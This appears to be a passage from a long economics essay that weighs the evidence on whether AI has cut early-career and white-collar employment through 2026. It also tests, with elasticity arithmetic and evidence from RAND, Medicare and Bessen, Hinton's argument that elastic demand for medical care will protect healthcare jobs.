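The Danish evidence points the other way. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI. They linked the answers to government records of jobs, hours and pay, then compared workplaces that encouraged using AI chatbots with those that did not.

In Denmark, too, early-career employment had fallen in several exposed occupations, but it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged AI use. The estimates rule out an effect of this encouragement larger than a third of a percentage point on the share of early-career workers, which started at about 8% and fell by about 0.6 points overall. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so adoption could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, which is a little under a quarter of the decline.

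The Danish estimates are precise enough to conflict with the American study. If adoption cut the number of early-career workers by 9%, an 8% share would fall by about 0.7 points, twice as much as the Danish estimates allow. The periods also overlap, since most of the American decline had happened by mid-2024.

The two studies most likely reach different results because they measure different things. Hiring someone to build AI into a firm's operations is a much bigger commitment than encouraging people to use a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even at workplaces that also provided their own chatbots and training, but those workplaces may still have been doing less with AI than the American adopters. Their data also end in December 2024, before AI could do most of the longer tasks it can do now.

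### Why comparing firms can mislead

Both studies compare firms, which shows how their hiring differs but not how total hiring changed. Economists call this limitation the missing intercept. Suppose two firms each hire 100 graduates a year, and one of them adopts AI. If both cut hiring to 90 because they expect AI to do junior work soon, the comparison shows no effect, even though 20 jobs have gone. If instead the adopter cuts hiring to 90 and the other firm hires the ten graduates the adopter turned away, the comparison shows a difference of 20, even though total hiring hasn't changed.

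Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such spillovers and found that the 11 occupations together kept a stable 20% share of all hours worked in Denmark, and that 99.5% of people who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. This makes a large effect on whole occupations unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about beginners, who are a small part of each occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard themselves mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible cause of the early-career decline.

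### Other studies of firms

Klein Teeselink's British study compares firms by how exposed their workforces are to AI, although it is sometimes listed with research on AI adoption. King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025) reports that highly exposed firms reduced employment by 4.5% on average after ChatGPT's release, and junior positions by 5.8%. They also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies. A firm full of programmers counts as highly exposed even if it has banned AI, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that affected such firms after 2022. Employment fell by 9.6% at high-paying firms and hardly at all at low-paying ones, which would also fit a slump in well-paid office work.

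Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), whom Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, address part of this problem by comparing occupations within the same employer in Sweden. They found that since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones. A bad year at a particular employer can't explain that decline, but a cause that affects exposed occupations everywhere could.

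According to SIEPR, two American studies from 2026 seem to contradict the idea that adopting AI reduces hiring. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, using data from the expense-management company Ramp, found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms bought AI for business use, mostly at the firms that spent the most per employee. Liu and Webber at the Federal Reserve found no evidence that adopting AI had reduced firms' job advertisements.

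As SIEPR describes them, neither result separates junior from senior jobs, and a firm can grow while hiring fewer beginners. Ramp's customers also include an unusually large number of technology firms, and firms that are already growing may be more willing to spend money on AI.

*Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 paper by Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. That is compatible with Hosseini and Lichtinger's results, because so few firms met their definition of an adopter. If those firms employ 16% of all juniors and have 9% fewer than they otherwise would, total junior employment is about 1.4% lower. The decline would be larger if firms that use AI without advertising for a specialist also employ fewer juniors as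 a result, and smaller if some of the affected juniors found work at other firms.

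## Why fewer junior jobs did not show up as unemployment

Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, from 4.54% a year earlier (Employ America, 2026). Yet firms had been hiring fewer young people into AI-exposed jobs for more than three years. Young people who aren't hired into these jobs may study or take other work instead, and then they don't count as unemployed.

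### One graduate in the statistics

Suppose a computer science student graduates in May 2026 and applies for programming jobs, but the firms have stopped hiring beginners. The government's monthly household survey would count her differently depending on what she does next.

| What she does | How the survey counts her | Raises national unemployment? | Raises unemployment in AI-exposed jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
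| Keeps applying, and has never had a job | Unemployed, with no occupation | Yes | No |
| Keeps applying, and waited tables as a student | Unemployed waitress | Yes | No |
| Works in a café while she applies | Employed | No | No |
| Starts a master's degree and stops looking | Outside the labor force | No | No |
| Wants a job but hasn't looked for four weeks | Outside the labor force | No | No |

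Someone looking for a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, not the one they want. A programmer laid off after two years would count as an unemployed programmer. Atkinson and Yamco use a similar example in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 6 January 2026) to explain why they don't sort unemployed people by the AI exposure of their occupation.

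The café job could make the statistics even more misleading. If the graduate gets it instead of someone without a degree, who then can't find work, unemployment rises among café workers, whose jobs have little exposure to AI. A comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations would then count the harm in the unexposed group, even though it began with a shortage of junior jobs in the exposed one.

### Fewer hires, but also fewer departures

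Unemployment can also stay flat during a hiring slump if fewer people lose their jobs. If nobody enters or leaves the labor force, the unemployment rate settles at s / (s + f), where s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find work. With s at 1% and f at 24%, the rate is 4%. If f drops to 21.6% and s drops to 0.9%, the rate is still 4%, although finding work now takes longer.

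In the United States, hiring and separations both fell after 2022 in the ADP payroll records, and Employ America called the January 2026 labor market "low-hire, really low-fire". Such a market is hard on people looking for their first job, though fairly comfortable for those who already have one.

### The Dallas Fed study

Atkinson and Yamco used the Current Population Survey, the same household survey that produces the unemployment rate. It repeatedly interviews a rotating panel of about 100,000 people, so it shows who moves into and out of work. They used the same exposure scores as the Stanford study to divide occupations into three groups, each with about a third of 2024 employment, and compared workers aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 55. Because some of the groups are small, they averaged the figures over 12 months.

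The most exposed occupations made up 16.4% of young workers' employment in November 2022 and 15.5% in September 2025. The share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about 5.5%, which is much less than the gap in the payroll data. But the two studies measure different things, and the Dallas group is broader. It includes a third of all workers, and its most common jobs are retail supervisor, secretary and customer service representative.

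Layoffs don't explain the drop, because young people in the most exposed jobs were no more likely than before to go from work into unemployment. Unemployed people were finding jobs more slowly, but this was true in all six groups of workers.

The difference was among people entering the labor force, for example straight from university. Young entrants' chance of immediately finding work in the most exposed jobs had fallen by more than three percentage points since November 2023, while their chance in the least exposed jobs had not changed. Atkinson and Yamco compared this with past business cycles and concluded that it was not a typical effect of a downturn. They warned that something else related to AI exposure, such as education, could be the cause.

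They then estimated how much this could have added to national unemployment. People aged 20 to 24 are about 9% of the labor force. If the whole 0.9-point decline had turned into unemployment, the national rate would be 0.08 points higher (0.09 × 0.9), which rounds to their published figure of 0.1. This is the most that the decline they measured could have added, because some of these young people took other jobs or weren't looking for one. The national rate changed by as much between October and November 2026.

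### Anthropic's study

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with unemployment among the 30% with none. Observed exposure counts tasks that people use Claude for at work. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment may have risen slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The unemployment rate for young workers in exposed occupations was flat.

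Anthropic sells AI to employers, so it benefits from a finding that AI has not put people out of work. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been one of the most outspoken people predicting that it will. Other economists can check the result because the study relies on a public survey and Anthropic has published its exposure scores.

Because a hiring slump might not appear as unemployment, Massenkoff and McCrory also measured the share of 22- to 25-year-olds who started a new job each month. The share starting jobs in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month. The share starting jobs in highly exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, the rate of starting exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022. This fall was only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 saw no such fall.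 The young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to studying.

The unemployment comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected what Massenkoff and McCrory call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed group doubles from 3% to 6%. It would certainly have detected layoffs of the most exposed tenth of all workers, which would raise unemployment in the most exposed quarter to 43% and the national rate from 4% to 13%.

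The design could miss smaller effects. An increase in unemployment of slightly less than one percentage point among a quarter of American workers would mean roughly 400,000 more people out of work. The design would also miss an effect that raised unemployment equally in both groups, which could happen if exposed workers who lost their jobs competed for unexposed jobs.

Other researchers have found much the same. SIEPR, using a different exposure measure, reports that unemployment rose in both the most and least exposed groups between 2022 and 2026, by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

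The Budget Lab at Yale University has checked whether a growing share of unemployed people come from jobs exposed to AI. Its first study, with Brookings, found no such pattern, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI was common at work. In an October 2026 update, the lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

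All the unemployment comparisons by occupation classify unemployed people by their last job. They are good evidence that AI has not put large numbers of experienced workers out of work, but they provide little evidence about people who never got a first job in their field.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

Sorting people by education instead of occupation avoids this problem because it includes graduates who have never worked as programmers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree. The table combines New York Fed figures with figures from *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), published by the local news site FingerLakes1.com.

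| Period | Unemployment among recent graduates |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | 3.6% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 5.7% |
| March 2026 | 5.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.2% |

Graduates are having a harder time than before the pandemic, but their unemployment rate fell during 2026, while AI was improving quickly. Underemployment has not improved. In the third quarter of 2026, 42.5% of employed recent graduates worked in occupations that don't usually require a degree. That group would include the computer science graduate working in a café. The share was the same in late 2025, when it was the highest since 2020. But underemployment was common long before AI, and some of these jobs require skill and pay reasonably well.

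In the 1990s and early 2000s, recent graduates usually had lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole, according to Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026). In *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, Olson (2026) dates the reversal to early 2019 and finds that by mid-2026 the gap was the widest on record. AI may have widened the gap, but something else must have started it, since the reversal came almost four years before ChatGPT's release.

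EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in graduate unemployment to a low rate of hiring throughout the economy. It argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause because hiring is weak across industries, and the information sector, which is supposed to be especially exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. This is a reasonable explanation for most of the rise, but it doesn't explain why young people in exposed occupations have done worse than other young people.

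Fairlie and Wu (2026) made the most thorough check on uncounted graduates in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used survey data up to August 2026 on people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's as their highest degree. Graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year because so many of them start looking for work at once. Fairlie and Wu expected that if AI was keeping graduates out of work, the effect might first appear in the summer of 2026.

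Young graduates' unemployment followed its usual summer pattern and did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted the "sidelined unemployed", their term for people who say they want a job but haven't looked recently enough to count as unemployed. Including them raised the graduates' rate by almost two percentage points, so the official rate misses a lot of people. But the expanded rate had not increased significantly over time either, as it should have if AI had been driving many graduates to give up looking.

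Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with only the previous four years, so an effect that was already present in 2023 would be partly hidden. They also excluded anyone still enrolled, so both of their rates omit graduates who avoided a bad job market by starting a master's degree. Those graduates may struggle later. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) found that unemployment had risen more since early 2022 among the youngest holders of advanced degrees than in any other age and education group. It also mentions federal hiring freezes and delayed research grants, which could easily affect new PhDs more than AI does.

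### Layoffs

Unemployment insurance claims are a more direct measure of layoffs. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matched claimants' last occupations to AI exposure scores. To test whether this method could detect layoffs caused by AI, the researchers looked at six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Claims from these firms' workers had been about 100 a week and jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among people from highly exposed jobs.

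Across California, they found no surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. These occupations' share of claims rose from 27.8% in 2017 to 2019 to 30.3% in 2023 to 2025, but the increase was not statistically significant. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which updates the figures monthly, shows that claims from highly exposed jobs fell by about 1.3% in October.

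Some groups did worse. Among people with bachelor's degrees, monthly unemployment claims from highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many technology companies are based.

Hyman and colleagues say they can't be sure that AI is responsible. They think the early increase in claims probably reflects the end of the pandemic boom, but they find it harder to explain the high claims of 2025 and 2026 that way. AI probably didn't cause most of the increase, because claims peaked only eight months after ChatGPT came out and then fell by more than a quarter while AI became far more capable. AI could still be part of the reason claims have not returned to their old level.

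Unemployment claims data contain almost no information about beginners. To qualify for benefits, people must have worked and earned enough before losing their job, so the computer science graduate could not claim. Hyman and colleagues therefore found no disproportionate increase in claims among young people and did not treat this as evidence against the payroll studies.

Companies' explanations for layoffs are less reliable than unemployment claims. Oxford Economics' briefing *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (7 January 2026) reports that a growing number of firms were blaming AI for job losses but did not appear to be replacing workers with it on a significant scale. Ben May of Oxford Economics suspected that some were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news, because investors would rather hear about new technology than about past overhiring.

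Even if employers' stated reasons are taken at face value, AI accounted for few of the job cuts announced in 2025. NewsNation reports a count by the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 cuts, about 4.5% of the total, and market and economic conditions for 21%. The cuts attributed to AI equal about 0.03% of the American labor force of roughly 170 million.

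Employers have blamed AI much more often since then. According to the headline of a June 2026 Outlook Business article that SIEPR cites, AI has overtaken every other stated reason for job cuts. SIEPR is skeptical and suggests that some companies are cutting staff to pay for AI investments. In a sense AI causes those job losses, but it isn't doing the work of the people who were cut. SIEPR also notes that human resources executives say AI's influence is more visible in jobs that firms merge or decide not to fill.

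Oxford Economics also argues that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, because firms would be producing as much with fewer people. In January 2026 it generally wasn't. This is useful evidence against mass replacement, but changes in junior hiring are too small to affect national productivity much.

### The figures for November 2026

In the latest jobs report, unemployment fell to 4.0% even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected them to add around 90,000. The unemployment rate fell because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people. Over the year, the labor force shrank by a million.

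Even on the extreme assumption that all one million people had stayed in the labor force and were looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%, roughly the same as in November 2025. The shrinking labor force therefore doesn't explain the lack of a noticeable rise.

Most of them are probably not discouraged job seekers, because the labor force also shrinks when people retire or fewer immigrants arrive. Dean Baker, an economist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), says net immigration was close to zero, so by most estimates average growth of 47,000 jobs a month was enough to stop unemployment from rising. After a few years of higher immigration, the same job growth would have left more people unemployed.

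In early 2026, California's official unemployment rate was 5.3%, but a broader measure was more than 10%, according to HCAMag's *Is California a preview of what AI does* (2026). The broader measure also counts people who want work but aren't actively looking, and part-time workers who want full-time work. It is always higher than the official rate, so its level doesn't show whether AI is affecting employment. To be evidence of that, it would have to be rising, and rising more among the people AI affects.

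### Hinton's prediction of mass unemployment

Mass unemployment had not happened by the end of 2026. American unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in the recession of 2007 to 2009, and nothing close to that has happened since ChatGPT came out. The evidence also makes it unlikely that AI caused a hidden wave of layoffs among experienced office workers, because the survey would count them under their old occupations and many would claim benefits.

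Young people's job difficulties alone could not have caused mass unemployment, because they affect too few people. If every 20- to 24-year-old in the most exposed third of occupations lost their job and kept looking for another, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 1.4 percentage points (0.09 × 15.5), by the Dallas Fed's arithmetic, and remain below 6%. For Hinton to be right, AI will have to replace large numbers of older workers too, and so far their employment in exposed jobs has held up.

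None of this refutes Hinton's forecast, because it has neither a figure nor a date. He was more specific in 2016, when he said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) points out that radiologists are in higher demand than ever. Amodei's forecast can also be checked. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and he has said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% over a similar period. If unemployment is still 4% in mid-2030, he will have been wrong.

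The data can still make an undated forecast more or less believable, but how much depends on the expected timing. For example, someone in June 2025 might have thought there was a 60% chance that mass unemployment would start within ten years, with any time in that period equally likely. After a year and a half without it, they should lower the 60% to about 56%. If they had given the same 60% chance to it starting within three years, they should lower it to about 43%.

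Hinton's remarks suggest a mixture of the two. He told Bartlett in June 2025 that job displacement was already beginning, and the fall in unemployment since then counts against a rapid version of his forecast. But he also expected AI to need a few more years before it could take over most software engineering. The studies mostly cover a period when AI could only do much shorter tasks than it can now, and many firms had barely begun to use it. If his forecast is coming true, the first clear sign should be layoffs rising among experienced workers in exposed jobs, such as programmers and call-center staff, but not among workers in other occupations.

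## Whether demand for care can protect healthcare jobs

Hinton expects AI to replace call-center workers but not doctors, because he thinks people would use far more medical care if it became cheaper. Few people want more phone calls about their bills. In his podcast example, doctors who became five times as efficient would provide five times as much care for the same money and keep their jobs.

A year later, in an interview on the podcast Big Technology, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said more generally that AI's effect on a job depends on whether the market for that work is elastic. He said that healthcare is elastic, but that call-center work is "not so elastic", so AI will replace everyone who does it. He also said elasticity was one reason his 2016 forecast about radiologists was wrong, since cheaper reading of scans had led to more scans.

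The argument has four premises:

1. When medical staff become more efficient, care gets cheaper.
2. People want a great deal more care at the lower price.
3. Someone pays for the additional care.
4. People still do some of the work of providing it.

Hinton has talked mostly about demand for healthcare, saying there is "almost no limit" to how much people can absorb. He has said much less about who would pay for it.

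### How much demand would have to grow

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) derives the condition under which an industry keeps its workers as it becomes more efficient. Suppose each doctor can provide A times as much care as before. If doctors' pay stays the same and competition forces them to pass on the savings, the price of care falls to 1/A of its old level.

What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Call it e (not the 2.718 of the training model). If e is the same at every price, people buy A^e times as much care. Each doctor now provides A times as much, so the number of doctors needed changes by a factor of

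A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

Jobs therefore grow if e is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The table shows the results for Hinton's fivefold gain and for a gain of 10%.

| Elasticity (e) | Care bought after a fivefold gain | Jobs left after a fivefold gain | Jobs left after a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as before | 20% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 times as much | 28% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | 45% | 95% |
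| 1 | 5 times as much | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as much | 224% | 105% |

Hinton's example is the case where e = 1. Providing five times as much care for the same total price takes as many doctors as before, so no jobs are lost or added in his example. His niece's work is the case where e = 0, because the number of complaints is fixed.

The size of the efficiency gain matters as much as the elasticity. If AI makes doctors 10% more efficient and e is only 0.2, about 7% of the jobs disappear. An aging population could make up for that within some years, but it could hardly make up for the 72% loss.

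### When doctors are only part of the cost

The formula counts only doctors' work as a cost of care, but patients and insurers also pay for nurses, drugs, buildings and equipment, and making doctors faster doesn't lower those costs. Suppose doctors' time accounts for 20% of the price of a treatment. If doctors become five times as efficient, the price falls by only 16%, rather than 80%, so people have much less reason to buy more.

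| Doctors' share of the price | New price | Doctors' jobs left if e = 1 | Elasticity needed to keep all the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% of the old price | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 60% | 33% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 84% | 24% | 9.2 |

This is a serious problem for Hinton's argument as he states it, because even if demand is as elastic as he supposes, most of the doctors lose their jobs when their time is a small part of the bill. In the last row, people buy 19% more care, so hospitals need 19% more of the staff whom AI has not made faster. Hinton seems to have noticed that cost shares matter, since he told Big Technology that the radiologist's time is a significant fraction of the cost of a scan.

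The formula also holds wages fixed. If more efficient doctors can demand higher pay, the price of care falls less and people buy less extra care. If doctors start competing for scarcer jobs, their pay may fall, which makes care cheaper and saves some of the jobs.

The assumption of competition also fits cloth better than hospitals. A hospital with no rival nearby can keep its prices unchanged and use AI to save on staff. Steinhorn (2026), in *I Interviewed A Doctor About A.I. In Health Care*, expresses this worry about the United States, where healthcare has been consolidating. If prices don't fall, there is no reason to expect demand to rise, and a fivefold productivity gain leaves 20% of the jobs whatever the elasticity of demand.

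### The RAND experiment

The most widely used estimate of the elasticity of demand for medical care is about 0.2. It comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran from 1974 to 1982. Researchers randomly assigned families to different insurance plans for three or five years. One plan made care free. Under the others, families paid 25%, 50% or 95% of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit. Because assignment was random, sicker families couldn't choose the more generous plans, so differences in how much care families used had to come from the charges.

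Families used more care when they paid less, but far less than five times as much. Results in *The Aggregate Effects of Health Insurance* (Finkelstein, 2007) imply that giving an uninsured person nearly free hospital care would raise their hospital spending by 37%. This is a fairly direct test of the idea that people always want more care "if there's no cost to it", as *Fortune* quoted Hinton.

With an elasticity of 0.2, a fivefold gain in efficiency would leave only 28% of the jobs. Later work has questioned the estimate, but not in ways that clearly support Hinton's claim.

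Aviva Aron-Dine, Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein re-examined the experiment in 2013 and found that families assigned to the less generous plans were more likely to refuse to take part or to drop out. This made the groups less comparable than random assignment should have made them. They also argued that no single elasticity can describe the results well. A family that expects to reach its yearly limit knows that care beyond it will be free, so it isn't clear which price the family is responding to.

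In *Correcting for Transitory Effects in RCTs* (2019), Balesh Abadi, Devereux and Omran found that participants' spending jumped in their last year in the experiment. They could detect this because some families had three-year terms and others five-year terms, so some were about to lose their plan while others were not. If people on the generous plans were getting treatment while it was still cheap, the experiment overstates how much more care they would use if it were cheap forever. Finkelstein reports that the RAND experiment found no difference between shorter and longer changes in insurance, so this remains disputed.

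### Charges, waiting lists and unmet need

The RAND experiment measured how patients respond to what they are charged, which is often very different from the price of care. Suppose a doctor's visit costs $200 and AI reduces this to $40. A patient whose insurance charges a flat $20 per visit still pays $20, while a patient who pays full price because they haven't reached their yearly deductible saves $160.

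More Americans than before may be going without care they want because they can't afford it. Steinhorn cites *New York Times* reports from October 2026 that employers, who provide insurance for 157 million Americans, have been raising deductibles to offset higher premiums, and that more than a quarter of Americans have medical debt. Cheaper care could bring back some of the people who go without, if the savings reach the prices they pay.

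In many places, care is limited by the supply of staff rather than by what patients pay. A patient may pay nothing and still wait six months for treatment because there aren't enough surgeons. More efficient surgeons could treat more people without any change in price. The shortage of doctors in American primary care could reach 48,000 within a dozen years, according to a book passage that Peter Lee reads in Microsoft's *What AI’s impact on individuals means for the health workforce and industry*. He expects drastic shortages in China and other aging countries too.

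Unmet need protects jobs well against small gains in efficiency and poorly against large ones. Suppose a region has 100 doctors but enough patients for 120. If AI makes the doctors 20% more efficient, the waiting list disappears and everyone keeps their job. If it makes them five times as efficient and the elasticity is 0.2, patients want as much care as about 166 doctors used to provide (120 × 1.38), and 33 doctors can now provide it. Without the shortage, 28 doctors would be enough.

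### The arrival of Medicare

The experiment also changed the insurance of a few thousand people while the hospitals around them stayed the same. If millions of people get cheaper care at once, hospitals have a reason to expand. Finkelstein studied the largest such change in American history, the introduction of Medicare. In 1965 Congress enacted this public insurance program for people aged 65 and over, and it began paying for care in July 1966.

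Before then, only about a quarter of older Americans had meaningful hospital insurance. In New England, 49% had no such insurance, compared with 88% in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. Medicare raised coverage to almost 100% everywhere, so coverage rose most in the regions where the fewest people had been insured. Using yearly data on about 6,500 hospitals, Finkelstein found that hospitals in those regions began to grow faster after 1965, relative to their earlier trend.

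Over its first five years, she estimates, Medicare raised hospital spending by 37%, admissions by 32% and hospital employment by 41%. These figures cover patients of all ages. The RAND results would have predicted that spending would also rise by 37% for people who gained insurance, but only three-quarters of older people did, which makes the increase 28% for all older people. Because older people accounted for only a fifth of hospital spending, the total should have risen by 5.6%. Her estimate is more than six times as large.

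Finkelstein's explanation is that a big enough rise in demand makes it worthwhile to build new hospitals and buy new equipment. New hospitals account for about half of the increase in spending. She also found signs that Medicare sped up the spread of open-heart surgery and cardiac intensive care, and that hospitals spent more on patients it didn't cover. Gaps in the data make the evidence for both weaker. Her estimates vary with the method. An estimate that leaves out newly opened hospitals puts the rise in employment at 19% rather than 41%.

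This is the best evidence for Hinton's view that demand for care can expand a great deal. Multiplying the RAND elasticity by the same factor of six or seven gives about 1.3, which would be enough for jobs to grow. This estimate is rough, because the response to near-universal insurance in the 1960s may not carry over to a fall in the cost of doctors' time.

Medicare also differs from AI in that it brought in a new payer, with very generous rates for the time, rather than making care cheaper to provide. Hospitals spent the money partly on staff, and employment grew faster than admissions, so each admission took more labor than before, whereas AI is supposed to make it take less. The employment figures also exclude most doctors, because hospitals did not employ them directly. Medicare shows that healthcare jobs grow when someone pays for more care, which makes payment more important to Hinton's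 argument than he has acknowledged.

### Who would pay

In the simple formula, all spending on care goes to the people who provide it, so spending and jobs change by the same percentage. For jobs to rise to 224% of today's level, spending would have to rise to 224% as well. Finkelstein puts American health spending at about 16% of the economy in 2004. From that starting point, it would have to reach 36%.

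In many countries, the government pays for most care from a budget that it sets in advance, so hospitals can't spend more just because patients want more. But a fixed budget also works in Hinton's favor. If care costs a fifth as much and the budget stays the same, hospitals can provide five times as much of it with the same number of staff. This is the case where e = 1, and it doesn't depend on how patients respond to prices, as long as they accept the care.

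In practice, there are several ways for the jobs to disappear anyway:

- The government may take some of the savings. If it decides to pay for twice as much care instead of five times as much, the hospital needs 40% of its old budget and 40% of its old staff.
- The hospital has to pay for the AI. If licenses and computing take 10% of the budget, 10% less is left for wages.
- The hospital may spend the savings on something else. A health service that needs fewer people like Hinton's niece could hire nurses with the money, or it could repair the roof.

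If insurers instead pay a fixed fee for each treatment and doctors provide five times as many treatments, the bill is five times as high. Insurers would then have good reason to cut the fee or refuse more claims. Cutting the fee by four-fifths would return the bill to its original level for five times as much care, but doctors would earn the same income only if all the additional patients turned up.

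Under pressure to save money, a gain in efficiency can lead to either more care or fewer staff. The title of Walker and Gorenstein's (2026) interview with the physician Bob Wachter, *'We Can't Afford All These Humans'*, puts the second possibility bluntly, although Wachter is cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a "golden age" of medicine. Patients might also get better care from a system that employs fewer people.

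### What happened to cotton, steel and cars

Demand for a product can also be elastic for decades and then stop growing. Bessen estimated how this happened in three American industries.

| Product | Early elasticity | Later elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, the amount of cotton cloth a worker could make in an hour rose nearly thirtyfold. Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills needed more workers despite the machines. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019) reports that employment and productivity in manufacturing generally rose together for a century or more, until demand no longer grew fast enough to offset the gains in productivity. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in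 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of that loss, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in such industries since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

He attributes this to people valuing some uses of a product more than others. Someone who can barely afford cloth buys one set of clothes. When the price falls, they buy a second set, and later perhaps curtains. A small price drop brings in many new buyers while many people are still priced out, but even a large drop brings in few once nearly everyone has all the clothes and curtains they want.

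AI could first add jobs and then remove them if healthcare followed the same path. If doctors become twice as efficient while the elasticity is 1.5, jobs rise by 41%. If the elasticity then falls to 0.5 and doctors become another two and a half times as efficient, jobs drop to 89% of the original level. Doctors end up five times as efficient, as Hinton imagined, but their jobs would have looked safe after the first step.

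Bessen uses health services as an example of a market where this might happen. Demand for them may be highly elastic today, he says, but rapid cost cuts from AI could exhaust it. That is one reason he limits his 2019 analysis to the following ten or twenty years, a period that ends between 2029 and 2039.

It isn't clear how far along this path healthcare is. Uninsured people and those on long waiting lists resemble the buyers of cloth in 1810. Well-insured people who see a doctor whenever they want are closer to the buyers of 1995, and the RAND result suggests that making care cheaper for them has little effect. Care also takes time and causes discomfort. Even if appointments were free, having five times as many would fill a good part of some people's week.

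On the other hand, new medical technology keeps creating new demand. There was no demand for MRI scans in 1960, for example, because the machine didn't exist. Health spending more than tripled as a share of the American economy between 1960 and 2004, according to Finkelstein, which suggests that demand wasn't running out. Her results suggest that the spread of insurance could explain about half of the growth in spending per person between 1950 and 1990, partly because it gave hospitals a reason to adopt new technology. If AI leads to many new treatments, demand for care might stay elastic for much longer than demand for cloth did.

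### Care without doctors

All of this assumes that providing more care takes more human work. Bessen points out that if AI can do the whole job by itself, demand no longer matters for employment, because "there isn't any demand for humans". People might then get much more care without any increase in the number of doctors.

Partial replacement is less drastic. If AI handles four out of five patients alone and doctors see the fifth at their old speed, doctors spend a fifth as much time per patient on average. That has the same effect on jobs as making doctors five times as efficient, so the formula still applies. But as the share of patients doctors see approaches zero, demand would have to grow without limit to keep them all employed.

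The record of past automation supports Hinton here. Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. Machines nearly always took over some of the tasks in a job and left the rest. Bessen expected AI to do the same, but he based this on what it could do in the late 2010s, when it failed badly at many tasks that people perform easily. Those limits are much weaker support for his expectation now.

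Hinton's own expectations also weaken the argument. He told Big Technology that AI would eventually read nearly all medical scans, with radiologists perhaps consulted on a few tricky ones. They would keep their jobs by doing other things, such as discussing treatments with patients. If so, their jobs would be protected by the work that AI can't do or that patients don't want it to do. Growth in the number of scans would help them only if it gave them more patients to talk to.

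### Whether AI has increased the volume of care

Hinton said more scans are already happening because AI helps radiologists read them, but he gave no figures. Faster reading also can't produce more scans if nobody is available to run the scanner, and Jones reports a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area alone.

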